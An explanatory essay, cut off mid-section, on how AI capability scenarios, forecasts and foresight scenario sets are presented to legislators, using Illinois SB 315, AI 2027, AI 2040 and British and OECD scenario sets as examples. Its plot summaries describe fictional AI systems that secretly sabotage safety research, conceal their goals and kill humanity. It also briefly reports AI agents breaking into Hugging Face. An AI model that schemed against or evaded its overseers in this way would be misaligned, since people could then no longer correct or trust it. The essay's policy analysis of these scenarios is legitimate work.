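# Communicating AI capability scenarios to legislators under deep uncertainty

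## What legislators are told about future AI, and why the future is deeply uncertain

A capability scenario describes what artificial intelligence (AI) systems might be able to do by a given date and how that could come about. Scientists, companies, campaign groups and government offices present these scenarios to legislators, who have to write laws now for systems that do not exist yet. Few legislators are AI specialists, and the specialists disagree about how capable those systems will be. Research on how to convey that disagreement comes from forecasting, the psychology of judgement, and planning methods that analysts developed for long-range decisions, such as those about a region's water supply, where nobody could agree on the probabilities.

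### A vote in Illinois

The Illinois legislature had two weeks in May 2026 to decide on Senate Bill 315. The bill requires AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework explaining how they measure their models' capabilities and the chance of catastrophe, and to hire outside auditors. Its sponsors announced it on 13 May, and the Senate passed it 52–5 the following week, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). The House passed it 110–0 on 27 May. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said in Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026) that AI was developing so rapidly that states had no choice but to step in rather than wait for Congress.

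The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes three plausible courses for AI progress between now and 2030, and found little consensus on which is most likely. Progress could slow or stop for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself. The resulting systems in 2030 could range from ones that still make things up and need a person to check them to ones that match or surpass people at cognitive work.

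The difference affects how much the bill's start date matters. Illinois lawmakers moved that date from 2027 to 2028, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. If progress stalls, the extra year matters little, since the auditors will examine roughly the systems that witnesses described in 2026. If it accelerates, their first assignment may be a kind of system that no witness had seen. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, made a similar point about a proposed federal law that would hold off state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a panel covered in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

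### How information reaches a legislator

Politicians have more information than they can use. Walgrave and Dejaeghere (2016) interviewed 14 Belgian party leaders and ministers for *Surviving Information Overload*, and argue that information is not scarce in politics and that the politician's problem is selecting it. *Information-rich, but time-poor* (2019) is based on interviews with seven opposition members of parliament and one adviser in Norway. Both groups are small and European, and neither study concerned AI. But American state legislators plainly have a great deal to read on AI alone. A trade association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, about 23 per state, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 109 AI laws enacted in that year's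 state sessions by 1 July.

With that workload, legislators learn much of what they know from talking to people. Most policymakers prefer a conversation to a written report, according to a Doris Duke Foundation document on sharing research, because it takes some expertise to find the relevant part of a report. In Illinois, Didech talked to the House's legal staff, and a working group of lawmakers looked into whether any firms could carry out the audits. They could answer that question because small specialist firms and the large accounting firms already existed, but they had no comparable way to find out what the auditors would be auditing in 2030.

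Legislators can also learn about AI from colleagues with scientific training. In a project plan for the New Jersey State Policy Lab, *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024), Anna Dulencin and Itzhak Yanovitzky wrote that many policymakers, especially in state legislatures, feel unequipped to deal with AI. They offered no survey to support this. They planned to send research to the scientifically trained members, whom other members already trust. Congress gained a similar channel in November 2026, when House members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, its members intend to help write bills, work out what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions, and inform Congress's response.

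Legislators hear rival claims at hearings. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, told Illinois legislators that three leading companies had reported, from their own tests, that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, testified in support of the bill. The head of a coalition of start-ups said the required audits would be expensive for firms with few or no lawyers. All of these witnesses had a stake in the outcome, and according to Shaw Local, they argued about present capabilities and costs.

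Closed briefings, by contrast, leave members no public transcript to show to someone who disagrees. Senator Bernie Sanders called one for 16 September 2026. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the invited experts as Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize in 2024; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at the software platform Hugging Face. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). A member who hears that in such a briefing gets a prediction from a very eminent man, with a date but no probability.

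Legislators are also given long reports to read. Bengio and colleagues' report runs to some 150 pages before its references, and it dates quickly. The team published an interim update after the first edition of January 2025 because the field was moving too fast for one report a year, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's study of the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois, takes 49 minutes to read by the institute's own estimate.

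Companies and their associations supply numbers that are quicker to absorb. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. As Broadband Breakfast pointed out, the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Anyone who accepts the figure also accepts the association's view of AI's future, probably without noticing.

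### An eight-page briefing booklet

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* is a good example of what a busy legislator might read. Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim wrote the eight-page booklet to accompany a longer report by the Federation and FLI, which is due on 15 May 2026. It describes three views of what kind of technology AI is. The first is that AI is largely hype and its present limits will persist. The second is that systems far more capable than people may arrive and escape control. The third is that AI is powerful but "normal", and that firms, armies and bureaucracies will take decades to reorganise around it.

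Reddie and colleagues then show how the three views differ on one danger, AI-assisted cyber attack. Someone who regards AI as hype thinks the concern is overrated. Someone who regards AI as normal expects defences to spread over a couple of decades and keep the danger manageable. Someone who expects superintelligence foresees attacks beyond human control in the near future and wants a revolutionary form of regulation. The booklet gives no dates and assigns no probabilities to the three views.

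It instead offers a set of questions to ask anyone who proposes a policy. Is the relevant actor a person, a person working with AI, or an AI system on its own? What is the evidence? Is the worry accident, misuse or loss of control? What evidence would change the advocate's mind, and does the advocate expect it to arrive while there is still time to act? The last question is the most useful in a committee room. An opponent of the Illinois audits who wants to wait for proof of harm would have to say when that proof is likely to come, and a supporter would have to say what finding would make the audits unnecessary.

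Reddie and colleagues close with recommendations that include better testing, more expertise inside government, and early-warning indicators tied to decision points. They write that these "are designed to hold across different views of AI's future". That may well be true of the package as a whole, but the booklet doesn't show how each measure would hold up under each view, so a legislator who leans towards the hype camp cannot see what each would achieve if her view is right. It also doesn't include what anyone expects AI to be able to do in 2030, which she would need a different kind of statement to learn.

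### Scenario, projection and forecast

Statements about AI in 2030 come in three forms, which are easy to confuse because they can share almost all their words.

| Form | The same matter in each form | What the writer vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | In 2030 AI agents finish software jobs that would take an engineer several days, developers having found ways round the shortages of data and power. | This could happen, and here is how. |
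| Projection | If the length of software job that AI agents can finish keeps doubling every seven months, they will finish jobs of several days by 2030. | The conclusion follows from the assumption. |
| Forecast | There is an 85% probability that by the end of 2030 AI agents will finish, four times out of five, software jobs that would take an engineer several days. | These are the odds. |

The 85% is invented for the example, but the projection is real. Bengio and colleagues based it on measurements in which AI agents managed half-hour jobs four times out of five. The projection can be sound and still mislead, because it depends entirely on the "if". In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time for the same measure at 4.2 months. Going from half an hour to three working days takes between five and six doublings,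 which is a little over three years at seven months each and a little under two years at 4.2 months.

A scenario describes future events as if they had already happened, so a listener has to remember without a reminder that the writer claims only that they are possible. A forecast states how likely an event is, but a legislator can judge the forecaster only by a series of forecasts, since an event with a probability of 85% should fail to happen about one time in seven.

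### What makes the uncertainty deep

All legislation deals with an unknown future, but legislators can often rely on ordinary odds. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people can measure the odds, as an insurer can from the records of thousands of similar houses. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unlike any others to group in that way. AI is largely uncertain in this sense. It has only one history, and the technologies it might be compared with developed in different ways. Bengio and colleagues mention the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off, and DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020. Legislators cannot tell from the record which of the two AI resembles.

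Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, set out the working definition of deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Under their definition, uncertainty is deep when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how things work, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes.

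AI capability clearly meets the condition about models. Experts disagree about whether the resources that drive progress will keep growing, whether gains in mathematics and programming will carry over to other fields, and how far AI systems can speed up AI research. They also disagree about probabilities, though people do offer numbers. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record. Both estimates can fairly be called low, but the difference between them matters to a legislator weighing a costly precaution.

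The disagreement about values appears when legislators consider laws on AI capability. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers proposals ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence. Supporters of a ban and supporters of rapid growth could agree on every probability and still vote differently, so better forecasts alone would not resolve the disagreement.

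Some questions about future AI are more uncertain than others. *Defining Uncertainty*, a 2003 paper by Warren Walker and colleagues, places uncertainty on a scale between certainty and total ignorance. Statistical uncertainty is near the certain end, and probabilities describe it well enough. Scenario uncertainty is further along, where people can list plausible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is. Recognised ignorance is further still, where people know that they cannot even list the outcomes. The score of next quarter's models on an established test is probably a case of statistical uncertainty. The general level of AI in 2030 looks like scenario uncertainty. Particular abilities that appear suddenly, without having shown up in earlier trends, come closer to recognised ignorance. A briefing that treats everything about AI as equally unknowable therefore leaves out information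 that a committee could use.

### Two ways of being too sure

Overconfidence means being surer of a judgement, or giving a narrower range, than the evidence or one's own accuracy justifies. Being too sure and giving too narrow a range are separate faults, so the results of an experiment on one may not apply to the other.

Suppose a committee adviser makes twenty statements about AI in 2027 and says she is 90% sure of each. If eighteen come true, she is well calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If only thirteen come true, she was right 65% of the time and was overconfident. Suppose a colleague also estimates twenty quantities, such as the cost of training a model or the number of people using one, and gives a range for each that he is 90% sure contains the answer. Eighteen of the answers should fall within his ranges. If only nine do, his ranges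 are too narrow, even if he sounds modest when he presents them.

A legislator can correct one of these faults and still have another. After reading several contrasting scenarios, she might widen her estimate for the arrival of human-level AI from "2028 to 2030" to "2028 to 2045" and remain just as certain about how to vote. Good calibration is also not enough by itself. A forecaster who answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question is perfectly calibrated if half of the answers turn out to be yes, but those forecasts are useless.

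A single surprise also doesn't prove that a forecaster is unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which experts gave an even chance that AI models would score 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics test. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the test's hardest tier. Results should exceed even-odds forecasts half the time. The size and speed of this miss suggest that the experts' ranges were too narrow, but establishing that would take a run of such misses.

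### The approaches and what divides them

People who brief legislators deal with this uncertainty in five main ways. Some tell one detailed story, as in *AI 2027*, which follows a race to superintelligence. Others present several contrasting scenarios, usually without probabilities, as the British government and the OECD have done. Forecasters survey experts and report probabilities. Analysts of robust policy, meaning policy that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, start with the decision and look for futures in which a bill would fail. Almost everyone also uses metaphors. Hinton, for example, called the Hugging Face break-in a "little Chernobyl", as NDTV Profit reported. Advocates of these approaches disagree about whether a vivid story makes readers too sure that it will come true, and whether adding more scenarios corrects that. They also disagree about what legislators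 understand of such material, whether legislators judge it as other people do, and whether it changes what they do in office. Another disagreement is about how much credibility people lose when the date in their warning passes and nothing has happened.

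## The case for one detailed story

The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit directed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has made the fullest case for explaining AI's future through one concrete, dated story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, from the clumsy AI assistants of mid-2025 to superintelligence in December 2027. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best human at every mental task.

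In *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, a podcast interview by Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), Kokotajlo called the AI 2027 story a complement to trend analysis and probability estimates. With unlimited time, he added, the team would have written a whole range of futures, but they only had time for two endings.

### How the team wrote it

The team started in January 2024 and kept asking what would happen next. They wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the period after it, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over, and did this many times. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores.

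Trend lines were less useful for 2027, because by then, in the story, AI systems do much of the AI research. The team therefore divided the year into milestones. The first is a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any programming task the best engineer at an AI company can do, only faster and more cheaply. Next comes a superhuman AI researcher, and then superintelligence. For each gap between milestones, the team estimated how long human researchers would need on their own, then shortened that time to account for AI's help.

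*AI 2027* uses a multiplier to express how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September, when OpenBrain makes a year of progress in about a week. This is why the story moves slowly for two years and then very fast.

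The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises to work out what companies and governments would do. In these role-playing games, people played the leading company, the US government and the AI systems. Some of the players had worked in government. More than 100 people commented on drafts. The team's first ending was a catastrophe, and they then wrote a more hopeful one that starts from the same turning point. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

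### The plot

During 2026 OpenBrain uses its AI to speed up its own research, while the Chinese government brings the country's AI companies into a single project. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. OpenBrain automates programming in March, and by September its newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning training has given it goals its makers did not intend, and it secretly sabotages research that would expose this. Staff notice warning signs and write a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times* in October. Congress, which has not appeared in the story until then, issues subpoenas. A joint committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with the Chinese project two months behind.

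In the "race" ending, they continue, and the government deploys OpenBrain's AI throughout the armed forces and the economy. The AI has many robots built and, once it has enough, kills all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain returns to a less capable model, brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can monitor. It then builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. The United States makes a deal with China's misaligned superintelligence, and a period of great prosperity begins, with a handful of people holding power over everyone else's future. AI 2027 does not recommend this ending either.

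### Why they prefer a story

A vague prediction, such as that AI will "transform society within a few years", is hard to prove wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues, by contrast, predicted in footnotes that the AI agents of mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. Anyone can look up the results. The team's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) checks the story as a whole and puts real progress at about 70–90% of its pace. But a list of predictions would be just as easy to check, so this is an argument for precise predictions, whether or not they are part of a story.

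Another argument, which depends more on the story form, is that writing out each step exposes gaps. Kokotajlo told Frazier that many people, himself included, had found their vague sense of the future incoherent when they tried to write it down. He and his colleague Eli Lifland ran workshops in which people spent a couple of hours writing out how they expected AI to develop over the next couple of decades. Several listed the advances they expected soon, skipped fifteen years, and put superintelligence at the end. When they noticed the jump, they decided superintelligence should arrive sooner. The exercise helped them find a gap in their thinking, but that doesn't show their new dates were better. A workshop run by people who expect rapid progress may also nudge participants to expect it.

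The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies the same exercise to policies, proposing that anyone who recommends one should try to write a plausible story in which it makes things better. Suppose Congress passes a law in 2026 that makes AI developers strictly liable, meaning they must pay for harm even if they were not careless. In the autumn of 2027, in the story, OpenBrain cannot tell whether Agent-4 is safe. It may lose control of the system if it continues, but stopping would give up its lead to China. The group cannot see what difference the liability law would make then. A supporter of the law might answer that she is worried about criminals misusing AI, and that courts would still be able to enforce the law in that case. The group accepts that answer because the debate is then about which future is more plausible.

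The same test applies to the Illinois audits. In this story, the one-year delay means they begin only after superintelligence has arrived. A senator who finds the story far-fetched can ignore that, but one who gives it a one-in-ten chance has a reason to ask what the extra year achieves.

The exercise has also changed the group's own plans. In a draft of their next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had a superhuman coder. The group then realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it. Still, the group treats writing a detailed scenario as a minimum standard for a plan. They compare it to asking a construction firm for a blueprint, which helps to weed out bad bids but does not mean the firm should get the contract.

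A story can also connect subjects that experts usually treat separately. Kokotajlo said he could find estimates of when AGI would arrive and essays on whether government should get involved, but nothing that showed how it would all fit together. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) In *AI 2027*, poor computer security lets China steal a model from the company OpenBrain in February, and the theft helps keep China close behind. In October, that narrow lead is the main argument against shelving an AI system that may be dangerous. A legislature might well send computer security to one committee and AI safety to another, and neither would see that the first problem made the second harder. The drawback is that the ending depends on every earlier step. If OpenBrain had protected its model, the people deciding whether to shelve the system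 might have had much longer to decide.

Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recommended the story in a quote near the top of *AI 2027*. He wrote that "nobody has a crystal ball" but that this kind of writing can help people notice important questions and illustrate the possible impact of emerging risks. He did not endorse its date or call its plot likely.

### How the authors signal doubt, and what the summary omits

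The full text of AI 2027 expresses a good deal of doubt, but readers have to look for it. The foreword to the print version calls much of the scenario guesswork. On the website, an expandable box at the end of 2026 says that everything after that point is much less certain. AI 2027 estimates that the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, which means it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Over five years Congress could hold hearings, pass a law and amend it, and voters would elect at least two new Congresses. A second box, in the October 2027 section, compares predicting the strategy of highly capable AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Separate supplements cover the timeline, the speed of later progress, computing power, security and the goals that AI systems might develop.

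Readers could easily misunderstand the year in the title of AI 2027. It was the authors' mode, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is an 82% chance that AGI will not arrive that year, and her median falls in 2030.

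These numbers are invented, but the real gap was similar for one author. When the story came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the team began writing. The team added a paragraph about this to the website's opening in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. It complained that newspapers including the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied it was confident about 2027, but admitted it had not reported its medians very prominently.

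Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors tried to give the most likely course for the big questions, such as timing, misalignment and the government's involvement, but filled in many details that they knew to be unlikely, including the AI's exact goals. The scenario presents both in the same confident present tense. The group concedes this problem in its essay on scenario scrutiny, noting that it would be awkward to write that "with 38% probability" the United States nationalises AGI. It adds that writing a detailed story can leave its author too attached to it, because people rate events that they can easily imagine as more likely. It recommends using footnotes and boxes to show which parts are firm.

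The group recommends giving busy policymakers a short list of main points, but the two remedies conflict. The AI 2027 website has a summary page with the plot, both endings and eight takeaways. It leaves out the medians, the fivefold range and the warning that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. Some takeaways are hedged. The first is that AI companies "may" automate their research by 2027, and the third is that superintelligent systems "might" develop unintended goals. Others are stated without qualification. The second is that superintelligent systems will dictate humanity's future, and the sixth is that the race between countries will end in war, a deal or effective surrender. A legislator who reads only this page will see the most frightening parts of the story with almost none of the uncertainty.

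### The dispute over the timeline model

Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that the forecast did not seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. When Frazier raised this criticism, Kokotajlo asked whether Farhadi could point to anything remotely as good, and said that the team would pay small prizes for the best objections and for alternative scenarios.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, gave a much more detailed criticism. It examined the calculation of when the superhuman coder would arrive, which titotal found to be a fairly simple program of about 300 lines. It mainly criticized the assumption that progress might be "superexponential". The forecast used measurements of the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system can complete at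 a stated success rate. Superexponential growth means that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, whereas in ordinary exponential growth the doublings come at regular intervals.

The choice between these curves makes a large difference. If AI can do one-hour tasks now and a superhuman coder needs to do tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, the time horizon must double eleven times. If the next doubling takes four months and the pace stays steady, this will take 44 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, it will take about 27 months. On this faster curve, the time horizon would become infinite after 40 months, because infinitely many doublings would fit into that period. A forecaster therefore needs a good reason for choosing the faster curve, and titotal argued that the forecast lacked one.

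The authors first replied that the criticism would not move their median much, and later conceded that it might. In July 2025 they reported changes that made their median for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In December they replaced a graph on the website after finding that they had drawn its original curve incorrectly. titotal had seen an earlier revision of the model and thought it addressed some of the objections, but not most of them.

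The authors also defended the model as the least bad one available. titotal replied that people should not base decisions on a model that has neither a sound theory behind it nor a good match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response from a third party, accepts that the curve was poorly justified but still defends the use of imperfect models. Its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. Legislators do have to act without a good model, but they have little reason to trust a particular year just because it comes from the least bad one. The criticism weakens the case for the date more than the case for the events, since spies could steal a model in 2027 or in 2033, and a company with a narrow lead would face much the same temptation in either year.

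### A story about what should happen

The group published its second large scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present it as a plan they think governments should follow, but they do not expect it to happen. In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sets out the plan's four principles. Governments would forbid the very rapid progress that comes from letting AI automate AI research. Developers would publish what happens in the data centres where they train their most advanced systems, including their training methods. Companies in several countries would be able to catch up with the leaders. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy computing power the other had built under it, for instance with kill switches. In *New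 warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, Kokotajlo told Axios that developers should reveal "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained AI system).

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* differs in form from the earlier *AI 2027* in ways that matter to a legislator. *AI 2027* is a prediction that splits into two endings, while *AI 2040* follows a single recommended course and compares it with four other plans that cover the main ways the United States could respond, or fail to. It also comes with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as how to verify the deal and how to find secret AI projects. Scott Alexander, who is not among its six authors, introduced it as a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

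*AI 2040* also combines a recommendation that governments adopt its plan with a prediction of what would follow if they did. If the United States and China sign nothing in 2029, nobody will find out whether the prediction for the following decade was right. The argument that people can later check a concrete story against events therefore applies much less to *AI 2040* than to *AI 2027*. The argument that writing out the steps exposes weaknesses still applies fully, because *AI 2040* had to show how its own policy would work.

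Critics can attack a story at its weakest point. Faster, Please!'s *Superintelligence soon* proposes that readers can reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if a key premise is plainly absurd, and applies this rule to *AI 2040*. That is too harsh, because the scenario's supplements on verification could be useful even if the 2029 deal never happens, but a legislator with only ten minutes to spare may well apply the same rule. Other objections are more useful to her, such as one from Tóth Csaba, who commented on the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues. He praised them for showing how each event would lead to the next, then asked why the US government, having decided that AI companies were too powerful, did not simply take them over.

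## The case for a set of contrasting scenarios

Government foresight units, which help departments plan years ahead, start by setting out several plausible futures side by side, a range that Kokotajlo's team had no time to write. They decline to say which future is most likely and ask which policies would do acceptably well in all of them.

The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and officials, argues in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) that policymakers should prepare for several outcomes because neither more data nor calculated probabilities will settle what AI will be like in 2030.

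Suppose a British minister wants to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. In the Slow Burn scenario, job losses are mostly limited to junior staff who do routine work. In Transformation Economy, AI displaces a large share of office workers by 2030, and most of the profits go overseas. A scheme designed for Slow Burn would be far too small for Transformation Economy, and a tax on AI profits made in Britain might not raise enough to expand it. By comparing the two scenarios, the minister can find that weakness without knowing which future is coming, but she might miss it if she saw only one.

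### How to build a set

The simplest way to build a set of scenarios is to pick the two uncertainties that matter most to the decision, draw them as crossing lines, and write a story for each of the four corners. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) crosses AI progress with workforce readiness to give four futures for jobs in 2030. Readers can grasp such a set quickly, but this one leaves out other questions a legislator may worry about, such as who controls the most powerful systems or whether criminals can get hold of them.

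Foresight units that study AI have mostly wanted to consider more than two questions, which quickly increases the number of combinations. For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, GO-Science chose five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, how widely people use AI, and international cooperation. It described two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 possible worlds. Its staff then compared every pair of outcomes and discarded the worlds that contained incompatible ones. Experts voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, GO-Science added job losses as a sixth uncertainty and scored each of the six from 1 to 5.

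The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, chose the scenarios in *The future of AI* by filtering a much longer list. Its staff began with 25 factors and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Nine questions allow 512 sets of answers, but ruling out one combination of answers to two questions removes a quarter of them. For example, CFG ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation would bring.

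The staff sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups, wrote a year-by-year story for each, and sent the drafts to 20 outside experts, whose comments changed some of the stories. For example, the first draft assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. Reviewers suggested that the rivals might settle into a long standoff instead, so the think tank wrote both endings.

Planners filter out impossible scenarios, but they also remove some that could easily happen. CFG left out futures in which anyone can download a very powerful model and nobody misuses it on a large scale. It said it did this "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. The first British set, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), similarly contains no largely favourable future. It also assumes that the British government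 does nothing new about AI. The report calls this implausible, but the assumption lets officials add a policy and see what it changes.

These choices make sense for a workshop in which officials test a policy. But a legislator who gets only the finished scenarios cannot tell whether a good outcome is missing because experts think it unlikely or because it would have made a poor exercise.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) is narrower, covering only how capable AI would become. It is a working paper for the OECD and does not represent the OECD's official view. Its four scenarios, each with two variants, are based on past trends, published research and interviews with nine specialists. The paper also lists evidence for and against each scenario, which gives a sceptical reader specific points to dispute.

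### Three sets compared

| | GO-Science | Hobbs and colleagues | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | British government office, with the AI Security Institute and the science and technology department; June 2026 | OECD staff, with nine specialists interviewed; February 2026 | Think tank, with comments from 20 outside experts; content as of April 2025 |
| Axes | Six, each scored 1–5: capability, access, security, adoption, job displacement, global cooperation | Pace of progress, broken down into nine abilities from language to robotics | Fast or gradual progress; one dominant developer or several competing ones |
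| Scenarios | Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy, Take-Off | Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues, Progress Accelerates | Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race, Take-off, with two endings each |
| Slowest case | Slow Burn: progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code, but skilled people are still better at open-ended work. | Progress Stalls: the best AI of 2030 closely resembles that of 2025. | Plateau: developers run short of good data and money, and AI settles into narrow uses. |
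| Fastest case | Take-Off: from 2029 AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and some systems conceal their goals. | Progress Accelerates: AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. One variant goes on to superintelligence. | Take-off: AI automates AI research, and superintelligence follows. |
| Instructions for use | Test policies in each scenario, plan for shocks, and write versions for particular policy areas. | Consider the full range of trajectories when making policy. | Test policies against the range of futures. Each scenario starts with its assumptions. |

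The slowest scenarios differ a great deal. GO-Science notes that even its lowest capability score means AI substantially better than today's. In the OECD paper's slowest scenario, Progress Stalls, AI agents in 2030 can finish software jobs that take a person about four hours, and succeed half the time. But the research group METR had already measured about 12 hours at the same success rate by February 2026, the month the paper came out. Hobbs and colleagues had written it using information up to October 2025. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than their slowest scenario describes.

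The slow cases may be the most useful part of these sets for a legislator who thinks AI is mostly hype. *AI 2027* is of little use to her, since she doesn't believe its premise. In Open Frontier, progress slows but powerful models become cheap and easy to obtain, and attackers generally outpace defenders. CFG gives Plateau two endings. In one, AI becomes an ordinary tool and people have time to adapt. In the other, a research group strips the safeguards from a freely available model, and ransomware attacks hit retailers, logistics networks and local governments. She can find a reason in these scenarios to spend money on computer security without changing her view of the technology.

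### How members of the public read the first British set

GO-Science commissioned Thinks, a research consultancy, to test the first British scenarios on 32 members of the public in three locations. Thinks chose people with varied backgrounds and opinions about AI, and each took part in two workshops. At the first, held in person, participants discussed the importance of safety, capability, breadth of use and constraints on AI. They then looked at summaries of the five scenarios, considered the risks, opportunities and plausibility of each, and returned to their priorities. Facilitators told them that the scenarios deliberately left out new regulation, and reminded them throughout that this was why none was especially positive. At the second workshop, held online, participants reviewed the findings from the first and discussed who should act on them.

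Participants agreed that safety mattered most. They found risks easier to imagine than benefits, probably in part because the scenarios concentrated on risks, but they had expressed more concern than excitement even before seeing them. They preferred AI Disappoints, in which progress is slow and investors lose interest. One participant explained that in this future "society is still here, and jobs are still here".

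Participants' views on plausibility are harder to reconcile with the foresight approach. The scenarios did not include probabilities, yet participants saw "AI Disrupts the Workforce", including its public backlash, as inevitable. They found "Unpredictable Advanced AI" largely plausible, and some felt it was already starting to happen. They were divided over "AI Disappoints" and "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", in which a company releases what may be AGI.

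The facilitators had asked about plausibility, so the study cannot show whether people rank scenarios unprompted. It was also small, and GO-Science acknowledged that it was quicker than ideal. Legislators might react differently. Still, these participants treated one scenario as a forecast even after hearing a careful explanation of why the scenarios looked as they did.

### The missing probabilities

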